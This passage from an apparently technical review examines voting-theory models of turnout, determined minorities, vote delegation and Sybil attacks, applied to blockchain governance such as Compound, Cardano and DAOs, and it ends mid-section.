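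Hodler, Luechinger and Stutzer (2015) study how Switzerland's 26 cantons made voting easier by introducing postal voting. The change was associated with higher turnout, but also with lower average education and political knowledge among voters. Since people with little education are usually underrepresented, this made voters more like the general population. However, the researchers warn that interest groups may try to sway poorly informed voters. If they succeed, a more representative electorate may not make more representative decisions.

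The Australian evidence is the strongest sign that raising turnout can move results towards what the whole population wants, because it shows who hadn't been voting as well as who gained when turnout rose. The Austrian study suggests that this happens only when voters and non-voters differ. None of the studies tests the theory's more specific claim that a small subsidy or a moderate cost can leave a majority with an even chance of losing. Testing it would require knowing how much support each side had among people who didn't vote, and how much voting would have cost them.

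## What happens when a determined minority always votes?

The committed voters in the previous section were a fair sample of the population, so the majority's choice usually won even if nobody else voted. If the only committed voters belong to the minority, they decide the outcome when turnout is low. In *Risky Vote Delegation*, Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Schneider (2022) analyse this case as a benchmark for votes in which people can delegate.

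In the model, f misbehaving agents always vote for the bad outcome. The number of well-behaving agents follows a Poisson distribution with mean n. Each of them gains 1 if the good outcome wins and loses c by voting. They all know f, n and c.

### When is a vote worth its cost?

If each well-behaving agent votes with probability α, the good outcome gets x = nα votes on average. As before, a vote that makes or breaks a tie is worth one half. This happens if the others cast exactly f − 1 or f votes for the good outcome, so well-behaving agents are indifferent between voting and staying at home when

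c = ½ e^(−x) [x^f / f! + x^(f−1) / (f−1)!].

With a single misbehaving agent, the right-hand side is ½ e^(−x) (1 + x). This equals one half when nobody else votes, because one vote then forces a tie, and it falls steadily as x rises. At c = 0.14, the only solution is x ≈ 2.54. The good outcome wins if at least two people vote for it, and half the time if exactly one does, so it wins with probability 0.82.

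With two misbehaving agents, a lone well-behaving voter loses by two votes to one, so voting is pointless if no other well-behaving agent votes. It is also nearly pointless if many others do. The benefit of voting is highest in between, and it equals the cost c at two levels of turnout x. At c = 0.14, these are x ≈ 0.34 and x ≈ 3.57. The good outcome wins with probability 0.025 at the lower level and 0.78 at the higher one.

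The lower level is unstable. If people expect slightly more than 0.34 votes, the benefit of voting rises above the cost and more people want to vote. If they expect slightly fewer, everyone prefers to stay at home. At the higher level, extra votes make voting less attractive, so turnout tends to return to that level. Nobody voting is also an equilibrium whenever f is at least 2, because no single person can change the result. The theory doesn't determine which of the three equilibria people will reach.

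The table gives both solutions at c = 0.14.

| Misbehaving agents | Expected well-behaving votes, higher turnout | Good outcome wins | Expected well-behaving votes, lower turnout | Good outcome wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 82% | No solution | – |
| 2 | 3.6 | 78% | 0.3 | 2.5% |
| 4 | 5.4 | 70% | 2.1 | 10% |
| 8 | 8.0 | 47% | 7.0 | 34% |
| 9 or more | No solution | – | No solution | – |

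Gersbach and colleagues use the same cost with n = 30, but for one and two misbehaving agents they report winning probabilities of 0.80 and 0.74 instead of 0.82 and 0.78. The difference seems to come from rounding down the turnout probabilities. The exact values are 0.0845 and 0.119, and using 0.08 and 0.11 reproduces the reported figures.

### Why voting collapses

Nine misbehaving agents always win at this cost, even though 30 well-behaving agents outnumber them by more than three to one. To see why, consider how large the benefit of voting can get. The derivative of the right-hand side is zero when x² = f(f − 1), so the benefit peaks when the expected number of well-behaving votes is just below f. At that point, the chance of exactly f votes and the chance of exactly f − 1 are each about 1/√(2πf). The highest possible benefit is therefore also about 1/√(2πf). If the cost exceeds it, no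 well-behaving agent votes in any equilibrium. This happens when f is greater than roughly

1 / (2πc²).

The formula gives 8 misbehaving agents at c = 0.14, 63 at c = 0.05 and about 1,590 at c = 0.01. Halving the cost of voting quadruples the number of misbehaving agents that the group can withstand. (Gersbach and colleagues derive the same peak, but their printed bound on the cost leaves out the factor of one half and is therefore twice as high as it should be.)

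The good outcome's chance of winning falls gradually as the number of misbehaving agents grows, then drops suddenly to zero. At c = 0.05, in the equilibrium with higher turnout, the good outcome wins 83 percent of the time against 20 misbehaving agents, 72 percent against 40, 51 percent against 63 and never against 64. A minority of 63 therefore gains a lot by recruiting one more member, but recruits beyond the 64th make no difference.

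The expected number of well-behaving agents, n, doesn't appear in the threshold. It affects the indifference condition only through x, so with ten times as many well-behaving agents, each is a tenth as likely to vote and the expected number of votes stays the same. With a cost of 0.05, a million well-behaving agents lose to 64 determined opponents. If they all voted, each would get 0.95 instead of nothing, but no single vote would matter, so each would prefer to abstain and save the cost.

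The coin-toss equilibrium, where a cost of 0.05 led to about 32 votes on each side, or 64 in total, has the same cause. In both cases, voting stops being worthwhile once the random variation in the margin has a standard deviation of about eight votes, because any particular result then has a probability of only about 0.05. When both sides choose whether to vote, each contributes half of this variation. Misbehaving agents contribute none because they always vote, so the well-behaving agents can sustain about twice as many votes as each side does in the coin-toss equilibrium, but this is still not enough once f is above 63.

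### When numbers do help

The result depends on everyone having the same voting cost. If well-behaving agents' costs are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of them who vote equals the benefit of voting. With 10,000 well-behaving agents and 64 misbehaving ones, there is an equilibrium in which the good outcome gets about 80 votes and wins 97 percent of the time. With only 1,000 well-behaving agents, no such equilibrium exists, so having more well-behaving agents does help in this case.

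If f members of a minority always vote in an electorate of n people, voting can be worthwhile for the others only if 1/√(2πf) is at least about f/n. The largest minority they can resist therefore grows in proportion to n^(2/3). As n rises from 10,000 to a million, this limit rises from about 250 people to about 5,400, but falls from 2.5 percent of the electorate to about half a percent. Even when the minority is below the limit, turnout among the others may be close to zero if people expect it to be.

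Concern for others would make a larger difference. It did little for turnout in the earlier elections because, in a near-tie, about as many people would often lose from a victory as gain. Here, when the vote is tied at 64 each, thousands of well-behaving agents have stayed home, and they all want the same outcome. Suppose there are 10,000 of them and each values another's gain at a thousandth of their own. Winning is then worth about 11 to each instead of 1, which has the same effect as dividing the cost by 11. The threshold rises by a factor of 121, from 63 to about 7,700. The lower threshold therefore depends on the assumption that members of the majority care only about themselves.

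### How much depends on the other assumptions?

Gersbach and colleagues assume that well-behaving agents know the number of opponents, f, but not who they are. They consider this assumption harmless when f is clearly above the threshold, since well-behaving agents don't vote then anyway. When f is below the threshold but well-behaving agents think it is above, none of them vote and the minority wins. If they underestimate f, some of them vote, but too few. For example, at c = 0.14, well-behaving agents who expect two opponents cast 3.6 votes on average. If there are six opponents, the good outcome then wins only 11 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent if well-behaving agents know the true number and coordinate on higher turnout.

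Uncertainty about the minority's size can be as harmful as a mistaken belief about it. Suppose c is 0.05 and f is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 40. However many votes the others cast, one more vote can matter for only two of the 41 possible values of f. The benefit of voting is therefore at most ½ × 2/41, or 0.024, which is less than c, so nobody votes. The minority then wins unless it has no members. If people knew that f was 20, its average value, the good outcome could win 83 percent of the time.

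Gersbach and colleagues also assume that the minority votes regardless of cost. In the 2021 version of the paper, they justify this by supposing that its members want to disrupt the system or value victory more than any cost of voting. They add that the assumption lets them study the most unfavourable case. The minority's strength comes more from this commitment than from its size, because ordinary self-interest would not make all its members vote. If 64 people are certain to win against an opposition that stays at home, any one of them could avoid the cost of voting without changing the result. If they all reasoned this way, the contest would return to the coin toss, in which neither side can rely on winning.

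The model also has no well-behaving agents who vote out of duty. Under conventional voting, each such voter would cancel out one misbehaving agent. With eight misbehaving agents and a voting cost of 0.14, if seven well-behaving agents are known to vote regardless, the remaining well-behaving agents face the same decision as they would against a single opponent. They win 82 percent of the time, and all of them abstaining is no longer an equilibrium. In a national election with 60 percent turnout, a few dozen determined opponents would not matter.

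Blockchains may have too few dutiful voters to provide this protection. Gersbach and colleagues argue that blockchains lack the social pressure that brings people to the polls in democracies, and cite turnout as low as 0.12 percent in some self-governing systems. If 0.12 percent of 10,000 well-behaving agents were dutiful voters, they would cast only about 12 votes.

### Head starts

A determined minority has the same effect as a head start in the count. Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada (2019; journal version 2021) study such head starts, which they call handicaps, in *The Effect of Handicaps on Turnout for Large Electorates*. They had in mind a two-round vote in which the lead from the first round carries over to the second. In their model, one side starts d votes ahead, and supporters on both sides decide whether voting is worth the burden c.

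If d is large enough, the only equilibrium is for nobody else to vote. The threshold is again on the order of 1/c², regardless of the electorate's size or how opinion divides. Gersbach and colleagues put it at 16 votes when c is 0.1, 1,592 when c is 0.01 and 159,155 when c is 0.001. If the two sides have different costs, a large enough lead still stops both from voting, because it makes voting unattractive for each side separately.

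Small head starts have less predictable effects, partly because supporters of the leading side may also turn out. In the earlier example with two misbehaving agents and 3.6 expected well-behaving votes, another supporter of the bad outcome who faced the same cost of 0.14 would gain 0.20 from voting. The equilibrium holds only because the example has no such supporters. When there are some, Gersbach and colleagues find that several equilibria are typical.

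A side with a small lead can even lose more often than it wins. In one equilibrium when d is 5 and c is 0.17, the leading side's supporters all stay at home, while the other side casts 5.3 votes on average and wins 52 percent of the time. The leading side's supporters rely on their advantage, and the trailing side has more to gain from each vote. This can happen even if most people support the leading side.

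Several existing rules give one side a head start. Suppose a reform needs 60 percent of the votes and at least 1,000 people must take part. Even at the minimum turnout, supporters must outnumber opponents by 200, so the status quo effectively starts with a 200-vote lead. Gersbach and colleagues cite Montenegro's independence referendum as a vote with both kinds of requirement. Leaked early results and vote buying can have a similar effect. Votes bought beyond the threshold are wasted, since the remaining voters have already given up.

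Their example of signature collection is a useful check on the theory. A Swiss popular initiative needs 100,000 signatures, so a person's signature is decisive only if exactly 99,999 others sign. The probability of this is at most about 0.0013. Someone who values the initiative at $1,000 would therefore sign only if they valued the time and effort at less than about $1.30. Yet six such initiatives reached a national vote in 2018. Either signing takes almost no time or effort, or many people sign without considering whether their signature will be decisive. The threshold is a reliable guide only where people make that calculation.

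### Does paying people to vote solve the problem?

Some blockchains pay participants to vote on which blocks of transactions to add to the ledger. Amoussou-Guenou, Biais and colleagues model such a system in *Committee-based Blockchains as Games Between Opportunistic players and Adversaries*. In each round, one committee member proposes a block, and the others decide whether to check that it is valid and whether to vote for it. A block joins the ledger if it gets enough votes. Opportunistic members want to maximise their own earnings, while adversaries try to get invalid blocks accepted, whatever it costs them.

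Members who vote for a successful block receive a reward larger than the cost of checking and voting. If an invalid block passes, every opportunistic member loses more than this reward, because the currency they hold becomes less trustworthy. There are always too few adversaries to pass a block by themselves, and enough opportunistic members to pass one without the adversaries.

Nobody voting is an equilibrium here too, since one vote cannot reach the required number. Paying for votes might overcome this, but members may then vote without checking the block, because checking is costly and nobody can observe whether they have done it. If all the other opportunistic members vote without checking, one careful member cannot stop an invalid block and would bear the cost of the check on top of the same loss as everyone else. In this equilibrium, an invalid block passes whenever an adversary makes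 the first proposal. If one member in a hundred is an adversary and the first proposer is chosen at random, this happens 1 percent of the time, however determined the other 99 are to protect their investment.

Telling everyone to check doesn't work either, except at one voting threshold. If all the others check, an invalid block will fail even if one member votes for it without checking, so that member can save the effort.

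Amoussou-Guenou and colleagues find a better equilibrium in which only some members check. For example, in a committee of 100 with at most 20 adversaries, where a block needs 67 votes, 46 members vote without checking and the other 54 are supposed to check first. In the worst case, an invalid block gets 20 votes from adversaries and 46 from the members who don't check, one short of the threshold. Any member who is supposed to check could therefore let the block through by voting blindly. If the loss from an invalid block is large enough, this risk makes checking worthwhile. If a block needed only 21 votes, every opportunistic member would be in this position, because 20 adversaries and one careless voter could pass an invalid block.

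A higher voting threshold can weaken voters' reasons to be careful, even though it looks safer. The published version, *Committee-Based Blockchains as Games between Opportunistic Players and Adversaries* (2024), adds a penalty under which members who voted for an invalid block lose part of their deposit. Invalid blocks can still pass if the penalty is limited.

These results concern small committees that vote repeatedly, so they don't carry over directly to a single vote on a software change. But they show that high turnout alone doesn't protect a group from a few determined opponents. Paying people to vote gives them a reason to turn out but doesn't encourage them to learn what they are voting for.

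### The Compound vote

Compound is a lending service that runs on Ethereum. Holders of its token, COMP, vote on how to run it and how to use its funds, and those with more tokens have more voting weight. On 28 July 2024, Proposal 289 passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636, according to The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* (2024). It allocated 499,000 COMP, then worth about $24 million, to an investment product designed by a group called the Golden Boys.

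Bankless reports that voters had rejected two earlier versions, which asked for 92,000 COMP. Michael Lewellen, a security adviser to Compound, linked the proposals to several accounts that had been buying COMP on the open market. Rekt's *The Humpy Dance* points out that only 57 addresses took part in the final vote. About 35 were in favour and 22 against, according to blocmates' *The A-Z of Compound Finance's Latest 'Governance Attack' Allegations* (2024). One person can control several addresses, so fewer people may have voted.

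People disagree about whether the winners were misbehaving. Lewellen wrote that their persistence could be considered a governance attack. The group's leader, known as Humpy, replied that the arrangement did not let anyone steal or divert the money. The trading firm Wintermute's governance account objected that Compound would have to trust the Golden Boys to return the funds. Unchained's *Compound governance attackers agree to cancel proposal in exchange for staking product* reports that the group soon agreed to withdraw the proposal, and the governance record on Tally lists it as cancelled.

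The vote partly fits the model, since a small and persistent bloc won a decision in which few people took part. In the model, however, the opposition collapses once the minority is large enough. Here it did not collapse, and lost by 48,555 votes, less than 4 percent of the total. At the price implied by The Block's figures, that many tokens cost about $2.3 million, or a tenth of the sum at issue. The preferences of holders who didn't vote are also unknown, so the result cannot show that most token holders, or the holders of most tokens, opposed the proposal.

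The model also leaves out an advantage the winners may have had, because it treats the number of misbehaving votes as fixed. On a blockchain where votes come with tokens, a determined group that falls short can buy more tokens and try again.

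## Does handing unused votes to unknown proxies help the majority?

Many blockchains let people who don't want to vote delegate their votes to someone who does. In *Vote Delegation with Unknown Preferences*, Gersbach and colleagues compare this rule with one that leaves those votes unused. They assume a fixed group of delegators who never vote themselves, perhaps because learning about the issue takes too much time. Everyone else votes, and each of these active voters favours option A with probability p, which is above one half. The delegators can't tell what any active voter wants, so they delegate randomly, with each vote equally likely to go to any active voter. A proxy casts all their votes for their own favourite.

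Since most active voters are likely to favour A, A can also expect to get most of the delegated votes. It might seem that this can only help A. But take three voters and two delegators, with p at 0.6. If the delegators abstain, A wins with probability 0.648. If they delegate, one of two things happens:

- With probability 2/3, the votes go to different people, who then have two votes each while the third voter has one. Any two voters still outvote the other, so A's winning probability is still 0.648.
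- With probability 1/3, both votes go to the same person, who then holds three of the five votes and decides alone. A's winning probability falls to 0.6.

The average is 2/3 × 0.648 + 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.632, so delegation hurts A. The 2021 paper uses the same example but puts the probability that one voter receives both votes at 1/9. That is the probability that a particular voter receives both, and any of the three voters could, so the correct figure is 1/3.

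If the two delegators voted themselves, and also favoured A with probability 0.6, A would win with probability 0.683. A delegated vote doesn't have this benefit because it only repeats the proxy's opinion. Delegation also makes the alternative that most of the five people favour less likely to win. Its probability of winning is 0.827 when the delegators abstain and 0.786 when they delegate.

### Why the less popular side gains

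Gersbach and colleagues prove that random delegation lowers the ex-ante majority's winning probability if active voters start with one vote each and their preferences are independent. This result holds regardless of how many people delegate, and it also holds when the number of voters is random.

The result follows from the theorem that equal weights give A the best chance. Each assignment of the delegated votes produces a set of weights, and no set gives A a higher chance of winning than equal weights do, so A's average chance over all assignments can't be higher either. The average is strictly lower if some assignment lets a smaller camp beat or tie with a larger one. With exactly four voters and one delegator, for example, no assignment does this, because a single voter who receives the extra vote still loses to the other three by three votes to two. A's chance then stays the same. The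 paper states a strict inequality for every case, which is correct if the number of voters follows a Poisson distribution, because every group size then has some probability.

The paper's own proof makes it easier to see who gains. Suppose there are i voters, and let u(k) be the probability that delegation reverses a lead of k supporters to i − k, counting a tie as half a reversal. A loses when delegation reverses its own lead and gains when delegation reverses B's. The net loss is therefore the sum, over all k above i/2, of

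[Pr(A has k supporters) − Pr(B has k supporters)] × u(k).

The bracket is positive because A is more likely than B to have a lead of any given size. In the example with three voters, A leads by two to one with probability 0.432, and B does with probability 0.288. Delegation reverses such a lead only if both delegated votes go to the one voter on the smaller side, which happens with probability 1/9. Delegation therefore lowers A's probability of winning by (0.432 − 0.288) / 9 = 0.016, from 0.648 to 0.632.

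The same calculation applies to juries whose members vote according to their evidence. A correct verdict is less likely when jurors who have no evidence hand their votes to better-informed colleagues than when they abstain.

### The effect of more delegators

The table gives the probability that A wins when the number of active voters is Poisson with a mean of 20 and p is 0.6. The last column shows the paper's results for a limit of two votes per proxy.

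| Delegators | No limit | Limit of two votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.814 | 0.814 |
| 1 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| 2 | 0.804 | 0.804 |
| 5 | 0.797 | 0.797 |
| 10 | 0.791 | 0.793 |
| 300 | 0.809 | 0.814 |

Without a limit, A's chance of winning falls at first and then recovers as more votes are delegated. Suppose 11 voters favour A and 9 favour B. One delegated vote can't reverse this lead. Two can produce a tie if both go to B-supporters, so B wins with probability 0.10. This probability rises to 0.18 with 10 delegators and 0.19 with 20. But with 300 delegators, A gets an average of 165 delegated votes and B gets 135, and B's chance of winning falls to 0.03.

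The split among delegated votes is mostly random when there are few of them, but becomes fairly close to the split among the voters as their number grows. If one side leads by d votes among i voters and there are m delegators, its expected final lead is d(1 + m/i), with a standard deviation of roughly √m. The ratio of expected lead to standard deviation is smallest when m = i, so delegation hurts the leading side's chance of winning most when there are about as many delegators as voters.

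Under the normal approximation, when m equals i, delegation increases the relevant variance by a quarter, which lowers A's chance of winning about as much as losing a fifth of the voters would. For the electorate in the table, A's chance falls to about 0.79 with 20 delegators, roughly what it would be if only 16 people voted and nobody delegated. In groups large enough for the approximation to work, delegation lowers A's chance by at most about 0.027.

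Gersbach and colleagues prove that A's chance of winning returns to its value under conventional voting as the number of delegators, m, grows without limit. From numerical examples, they conjecture that the chance first falls and then rises as m increases. With a fixed number of voters, ties can make it fall and rise more than once. For example, three voters choose A with probability 0.648 if there are no delegators, 0.624 if there is one, 0.632 if there are two, 0.627 if there are three and 0.632 if there are four.

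They also prove that for any fixed p above one half, A becomes almost certain to win as the number of voters grows, no matter how many delegators there are. But delegation can still hurt A in a large electorate if opinion is closely divided. With 1,000 voters, 1,000 delegators and p at 0.51, delegation lowers A's chance of winning from about 0.74 to 0.71.

### Limits on votes per proxy

One remedy is to limit how many votes one person can cast. Gersbach and colleagues describe a procedure that assigns delegated votes one at a time. If a vote goes to somebody who has reached the limit, the procedure draws another voter. Once everybody has reached the limit, the remaining votes are void.

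However, the paper's formula for A's winning probability describes a different rule. It caps each side's total at the limit multiplied by the number of voters on that side. With three voters, two delegators and a limit of two votes per voter, the results differ when two voters favour A, one favours B and both delegators pick the B-supporter. Under the procedure, the B-supporter keeps one delegated vote and the other goes to an A-supporter, so A wins by three votes to two. Under the formula, the surplus vote is lost and the sides tie at two votes each. Overall, A wins with probability 0.648 under the procedure and 0.640 under the formula, compared with 0.632 without a limit.

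The results in the table come from the formula. With two delegators, the published probability is the same to six decimals with and without the limit. The two would differ if the limit applied to each voter, because both delegators would pick the same person about one time in 20. With 10 delegators, a limit on each voter would give A a chance of about 0.80, so it protects A better than the published figure of 0.793 suggests.

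The paper's theorem that delegation with a limit also favours the less popular side needs a small correction for the same reason. A's chance of winning under this procedure can't exceed its chance under conventional voting, because equal weights are still best for A, but the two chances can be equal, as the example with three voters shows. Gersbach and colleagues also conjecture that A never does worse with a limit than with unlimited delegation. Their numerical results support this, but they haven't proved it.

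A strict limit works largely by discarding votes. With 20 voters, 300 delegators and a limit of two votes per voter, 280 of the delegated votes are void and each voter ends up with two, so A's chance of winning is the same as if nobody had delegated.

### When preferences are not independent

Delegation can help A if the voters' preferences are correlated. In an example by Gersbach and colleagues, A has four supporters with probability 0.6 and one supporter with probability 0.4, while B always has two. Without delegation, A wins with probability 0.6. Adding one delegator doesn't change the result when A has four supporters, because A still wins by at least one vote. When A has only one, the delegated vote goes to that supporter with probability 1/3 and produces a tie, which A wins half the time. A's chance of winning rises to 0.6 + 0.4 × 1/3 × 1/2, or about 0.67.

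A gains here because it either leads comfortably or trails narrowly, so delegation can reverse B's leads but not A's. According to the paper, the gain can approach 0.25. Suppose B has 500 supporters, and A has 1,000 with probability 0.51 and 499 otherwise. A hundred delegated votes can't overturn A's large lead, but they make the close contest nearly a coin toss, so A's chance of winning rises from 0.51 to about 0.73.

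The earlier example, in which p is 0.9 with probability 0.4 and 0.45 otherwise, is a less contrived case. With 101 voters and as many delegators, delegation raises A's chance of winning from about 0.49 to 0.51. But correlation alone isn't enough to reverse the theorem's conclusion. If, for every number of supporters that makes a majority, A is still more likely than B to have that number, equal weights remain best for A and random delegation still hurts it.

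Even when delegation helps the ex-ante majority, it doesn't help the realised majority among the voters. In the paper's example, all the extra wins that delegation gives A occur when B has two supporters and A has one.

### When some voters start with more votes

Blockchains usually give people one vote for each unit of currency they hold, so voting weights are unequal before anyone delegates. *Effects of Vote Delegation in Blockchains* (Gersbach et al., revised July 2025) extends the model to this case. Delegators still pick proxies at random, so a small holder is as likely to receive a delegated vote as a large one.

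A's chance of winning is lowest, at p, when one voter holds more than half the votes, so delegation can't lower it in that case and may raise it. Suppose three voters have 1, 2 and 4 votes, p is 0.6, and two delegators have one vote each.

| Recipients of the two votes | Probability | New weights | A's winning probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go to the holder of 1 | 1/9 | 3, 2, 4 | 0.648 |
| Both go to the holder of 2 | 1/9 | 1, 4, 4 | 0.648 |
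| One each to the holders of 1 and 2 | 2/9 | 2, 3, 4 | 0.648 |
| At least one goes to the holder of 4 | 5/9 | 2, 2, 5 or 1, 3, 5 or 1, 2, 6 | 0.600 |

A's chance of winning rises from 0.600 to 0.621. The largest holder loses control only if both delegated votes go to the other two voters, which happens four times in nine. With 100 delegators instead of two, each of the three voters would have roughly a third of the votes, and A's chance would be 0.648. In general, when there are many delegators with equal weights, A's chance is close to its value under equal voting, whatever weights the voters started with.

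A single delegator with many votes can have a much larger effect, in either direction. Suppose 101 voters have one vote each and a delegator has 200. Whoever receives the 200 votes decides the outcome alone, so A's chance of winning falls from 0.98 to 0.6. The loss can approach 0.5 if p is just above 0.5 and the electorate is very large.

The possible gain seems to be smaller. Shahkar (2022), in *Vote Delegation in a Voting with Weighted Majority Rule*, shows that one delegator can raise A's chance by at most 0.25 in groups of up to nine voters, and conjectures that the same limit holds for larger groups. The gain comes close to this limit when delegation creates a rival to a dominant voter. Suppose one voter has 10,000 votes, 100 others have one each, and a delegator has 9,999. The delegator will almost certainly pick one of the 100, who then also has 10,000 votes. The two large holders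 decide the result if they agree; otherwise their votes cancel and the other 99 voters decide. With p at 0.6, A's chance rises from 0.6 to about 0.83.

The effect of delegation is harder to predict when the weights are unequal but no voter dominates. Gersbach and colleagues generated 400 random sets of weights for 10 voters and calculated A's chance of winning with each set at p = 0.7. The correlation between A's chance and the Gini coefficient of the weights, a common measure of inequality, was −0.96, so A generally did better when the weights were more equal.

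But in a similar simulation, Shahkar found that A's chance sometimes rose as the weights became less equal, under each of three measures of inequality. This can happen with only three voters. Weights of 3, 3 and 1 are less equal than weights of 2, 1 and 1 (their Gini coefficients are 0.19 and 0.17), but at p = 0.6 they give A a higher probability of winning (0.648 compared with 0.624). With weights of 3, 3 and 1, any two voters outvote the third, while with weights of 2, 1 and 1, the person with two votes can force a tie against the other two. A's chance depends on which small groups can defeat larger ones, and a measure of inequality reflects this only roughly.

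For the same reason, an organiser who controlled where delegated votes went couldn't always help A most by giving them to the weakest voter. Shahkar finds that this is best for A with fewer than five voters, but not always with five or more. Suppose five people have 1, 3, 3, 3 and 8 votes, and p is 0.6. Giving one extra vote to the weakest lowers A's chance of winning from 0.642 to 0.636, because the weakest and the strongest can then outvote the other three. Giving it to somebody with three votes raises A's chance to 0.648, because the middle three can then outvote the weakest and the strongest.

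### Large holders in practice

Some blockchain organisations have a dominant voter. In *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) study 48 decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), blockchain organisations whose members vote with tokens on how to run software and spend shared funds. In 39 of them, the ten largest holders together have more than half the voting power. In three, a single intermediary has more than half. Convex has 53 percent of the voting power in Curve, StakeDAO has 57 percent in Angle and Aura has 65 percent in Balancer.

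These intermediaries became dominant because token holders gave up their votes for financial reasons. The three DAOs share profits with members who lock up their tokens, and pay the most to those who choose the longest lock-up, which is one year in Balancer and four in the others. An intermediary locks up tokens for its customers and gives them a substitute that they can sell at any time. The customers keep most of the profits, but the intermediary gets the votes. If an intermediary casts its votes as a bloc, random delegation by other members can't make the ex-ante majority worse off in these DAOs. But the handover of votes that created the dominant voter was far from random, and it had the opposite effect from delegation by many small voters in the model.

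Ordinary delegation also tends to concentrate votes. Pahari and colleagues compared the share of voting power held by the ten largest proxies with the share held by the ten largest direct voters. The proxies' share was more than 5 percentage points higher in a fifth of the DAOs, and 19.5 points higher in Gitcoin. The difference was negligible in about 40 percent of the DAOs that allow delegation, apparently because few people use it. The one exception to the pattern was 0x, which lets holders divide their votes among several proxies. The theory suggests this feature is useful because it turns one heavy delegator into several lighter ones.

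These figures describe how concentrated voting power is. They don't show whether delegation changed any result, only that proxies aren't equally likely to receive votes. Having many proxies also doesn't mean that they share the votes evenly. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026) points out that an organisation can have thousands of registered delegates while a few of them hold most of the delegated votes.

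Delegators often have unequal voting power too. *Does Delegation Deliver?* (2026) examines delegation to validators, who check transactions on a blockchain. Between 80 and 135 delegators, about 0.02 percent of all delegators, control 66 percent of the stake. These are accounts that decide where stake goes, and some belong to intermediaries that manage many people's money. Votes on software changes may be less concentrated. But if a few delegators hold this much voting power, their choices don't average out, and each can give one proxy a large share of the votes.

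A holder can also be decisive with far less than half the votes. *Swimming with Whales* (Zhang, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) studies Project Catalyst, which funds projects on the Cardano blockchain. In its thirteenth funding round, the median stake was 3,604 ADA, Cardano's currency, and the largest was about 182 million, roughly 50,000 times as much. Projects with the most support received money until the budget ran out, and the last successful ones needed support from only about 7 percent of the stake. A large holder can supply much of that alone. The researchers' own project won funding with 92 percent of its votes from one holder. But another project won without the largest holder's support, receiving more than 500 million votes.

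### Fake identities

Random delegation also rewards Sybil attacks, in which one person pretends to be many. Somebody can divide their currency among hundreds of blockchain addresses at little cost. If delegators choose among addresses at random, each extra address increases its owner's chance of receiving votes, however little currency the address holds.

Suppose 100 honest voters and 900 delegators have one vote each, and an attacker has one vote's worth of currency. With a single address, the attacker can expect about 9 delegated votes. If the attacker splits the currency among 200 addresses, they control two thirds of the possible proxies and can expect 600 delegated votes, a majority of the 1,001 votes. If there were fewer delegated votes than honest voters, the attacker would not have a majority even after receiving all of them.

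Gersbach and colleagues treat a successful attacker as a dominant voter who favours A with probability p, so A's chance of winning falls to p. This is too optimistic if somebody creates 200 identities in order to block A, because that attacker will always vote for B and A's chance falls to zero. In either case, their advice is to forbid delegation if such attacks cannot be prevented. A limit on votes per proxy offers little protection, because the attacker can keep each address below the limit.

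Fake identities can also defeat rules that reduce the influence of large holders. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, five people have stakes of 10, 90, 100, 200 and 600. With one vote per unit, the largest holder decides alone, so at p = 0.6 A wins with probability 0.6. If each person's weight is the square root of their stake, the largest holder needs support from someone else, and A's chance rises to 0.648. But if the holder divides the 600 units equally between two addresses, their combined weight rises from 24.5 to 34.6, and A's chance falls to 0.636. With three addresses, the combined weight is 42.4, more than the other four people have together, so the holder decides alone again.

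When each identity has one vote, fake voters are dangerous even without delegation. Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, consider a rule that adds votes for the status quo. Let σ be the share of fake identities in the electorate and μ the share of honest people who don't vote. If the honest voters are a representative sample, the rule must add at least σ votes to stop the fakes from forcing through a change that most honest people oppose. But the fakes may instead all vote for the status quo. To pass a change they all support, the honest voters must then outnumber the fake and added votes combined, so 1 − σ − μ must exceed 2σ. The rule can therefore meet both goals only if 3σ + μ < 1. If half the electorate consists of honest people who don't vote, fewer than one identity in six can be fake.

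If non-voters may be unrepresentative, the condition becomes 3σ + 2μ < 1, because the extra votes must also cover the case where every non-voter favours the status quo. Meir and colleagues prove that no other rule can tolerate more fakes and non-voters.

When every active identity has one vote, random delegation doesn't change the fakes' expected share of the votes. If fakes cast 20 percent of the votes without delegation, they also receive 20 percent of the delegated votes on average. But in a stake-weighted vote, addresses with almost no stake receive as many delegated votes as any other address, which is how the attacker in the earlier example turned one vote into about 600.

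Gersbach and colleagues list several defences. An organiser can count only balances held before the vote was announced, or require people to hold their currency for some time before voting. Project Catalyst requires advance registration and reveals the exact voting rules only after registration closes. These measures stop last-minute attacks, but somebody who expects a vote can prepare addresses early. An organiser can also link every address to a verified person. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) warns that attackers can buy or fabricate identity credentials, so verification protects a vote only if the credentials cost more than control of the result is worth.

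Cardano makes fake proxies more expensive by requiring anyone who wants to represent others to lock up a deposit of 500 ADA, according to *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026). This would deter an attacker with little money, since 200 fake proxies would require 100,000 ADA. But the largest holder in Project Catalyst's thirteenth round had enough ADA for more than 360,000 deposits. Cardano also lets people choose "Abstain" instead of a proxy, which keeps their votes out of the count.

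## What if people choose to delegate and some proxies are hostile?

Unlike the delegators in the previous section, who never voted, the well-behaving agents in *Risky Vote Delegation* choose between voting, which costs c, and delegating, which is free. The paper also drops Gersbach and colleagues' assumption that every possible proxy is more likely than not to favour A. A delegator's proxy may be one of f misbehaving agents, who always vote for the bad outcome. As before, the number of well-behaving agents is Poisson with mean n, and each gains 1 if the good outcome wins.

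Gersbach and colleagues give each delegated vote to a randomly chosen active voter, because nobody can recognise the misbehaving agents. If three well-behaving and two misbehaving agents vote, each delegated vote helps the good outcome with probability 3/5. The analysis also roughly applies to votes weighted by stake if the chance of receiving a delegated vote is proportional to the proxy's stake.

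The paper concludes that when f is low, delegation does better than conventional voting; when f is moderate, delegation fails but conventional voting can still succeed; and when f is high, both fail. In a more exact calculation, delegation's advantage at low f mostly disappears. The conclusion about moderate f is true of small groups but not of very large ones.

### Voting, delegating and abstaining

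Suppose each well-behaving agent delegates with probability γ and votes otherwise. Because the number of these agents follows a Poisson distribution, the number who delegate, D, and the number who vote, V, are independent, with means nγ and n(1 − γ). Each agent expects the same numbers of delegators and voters among the others.

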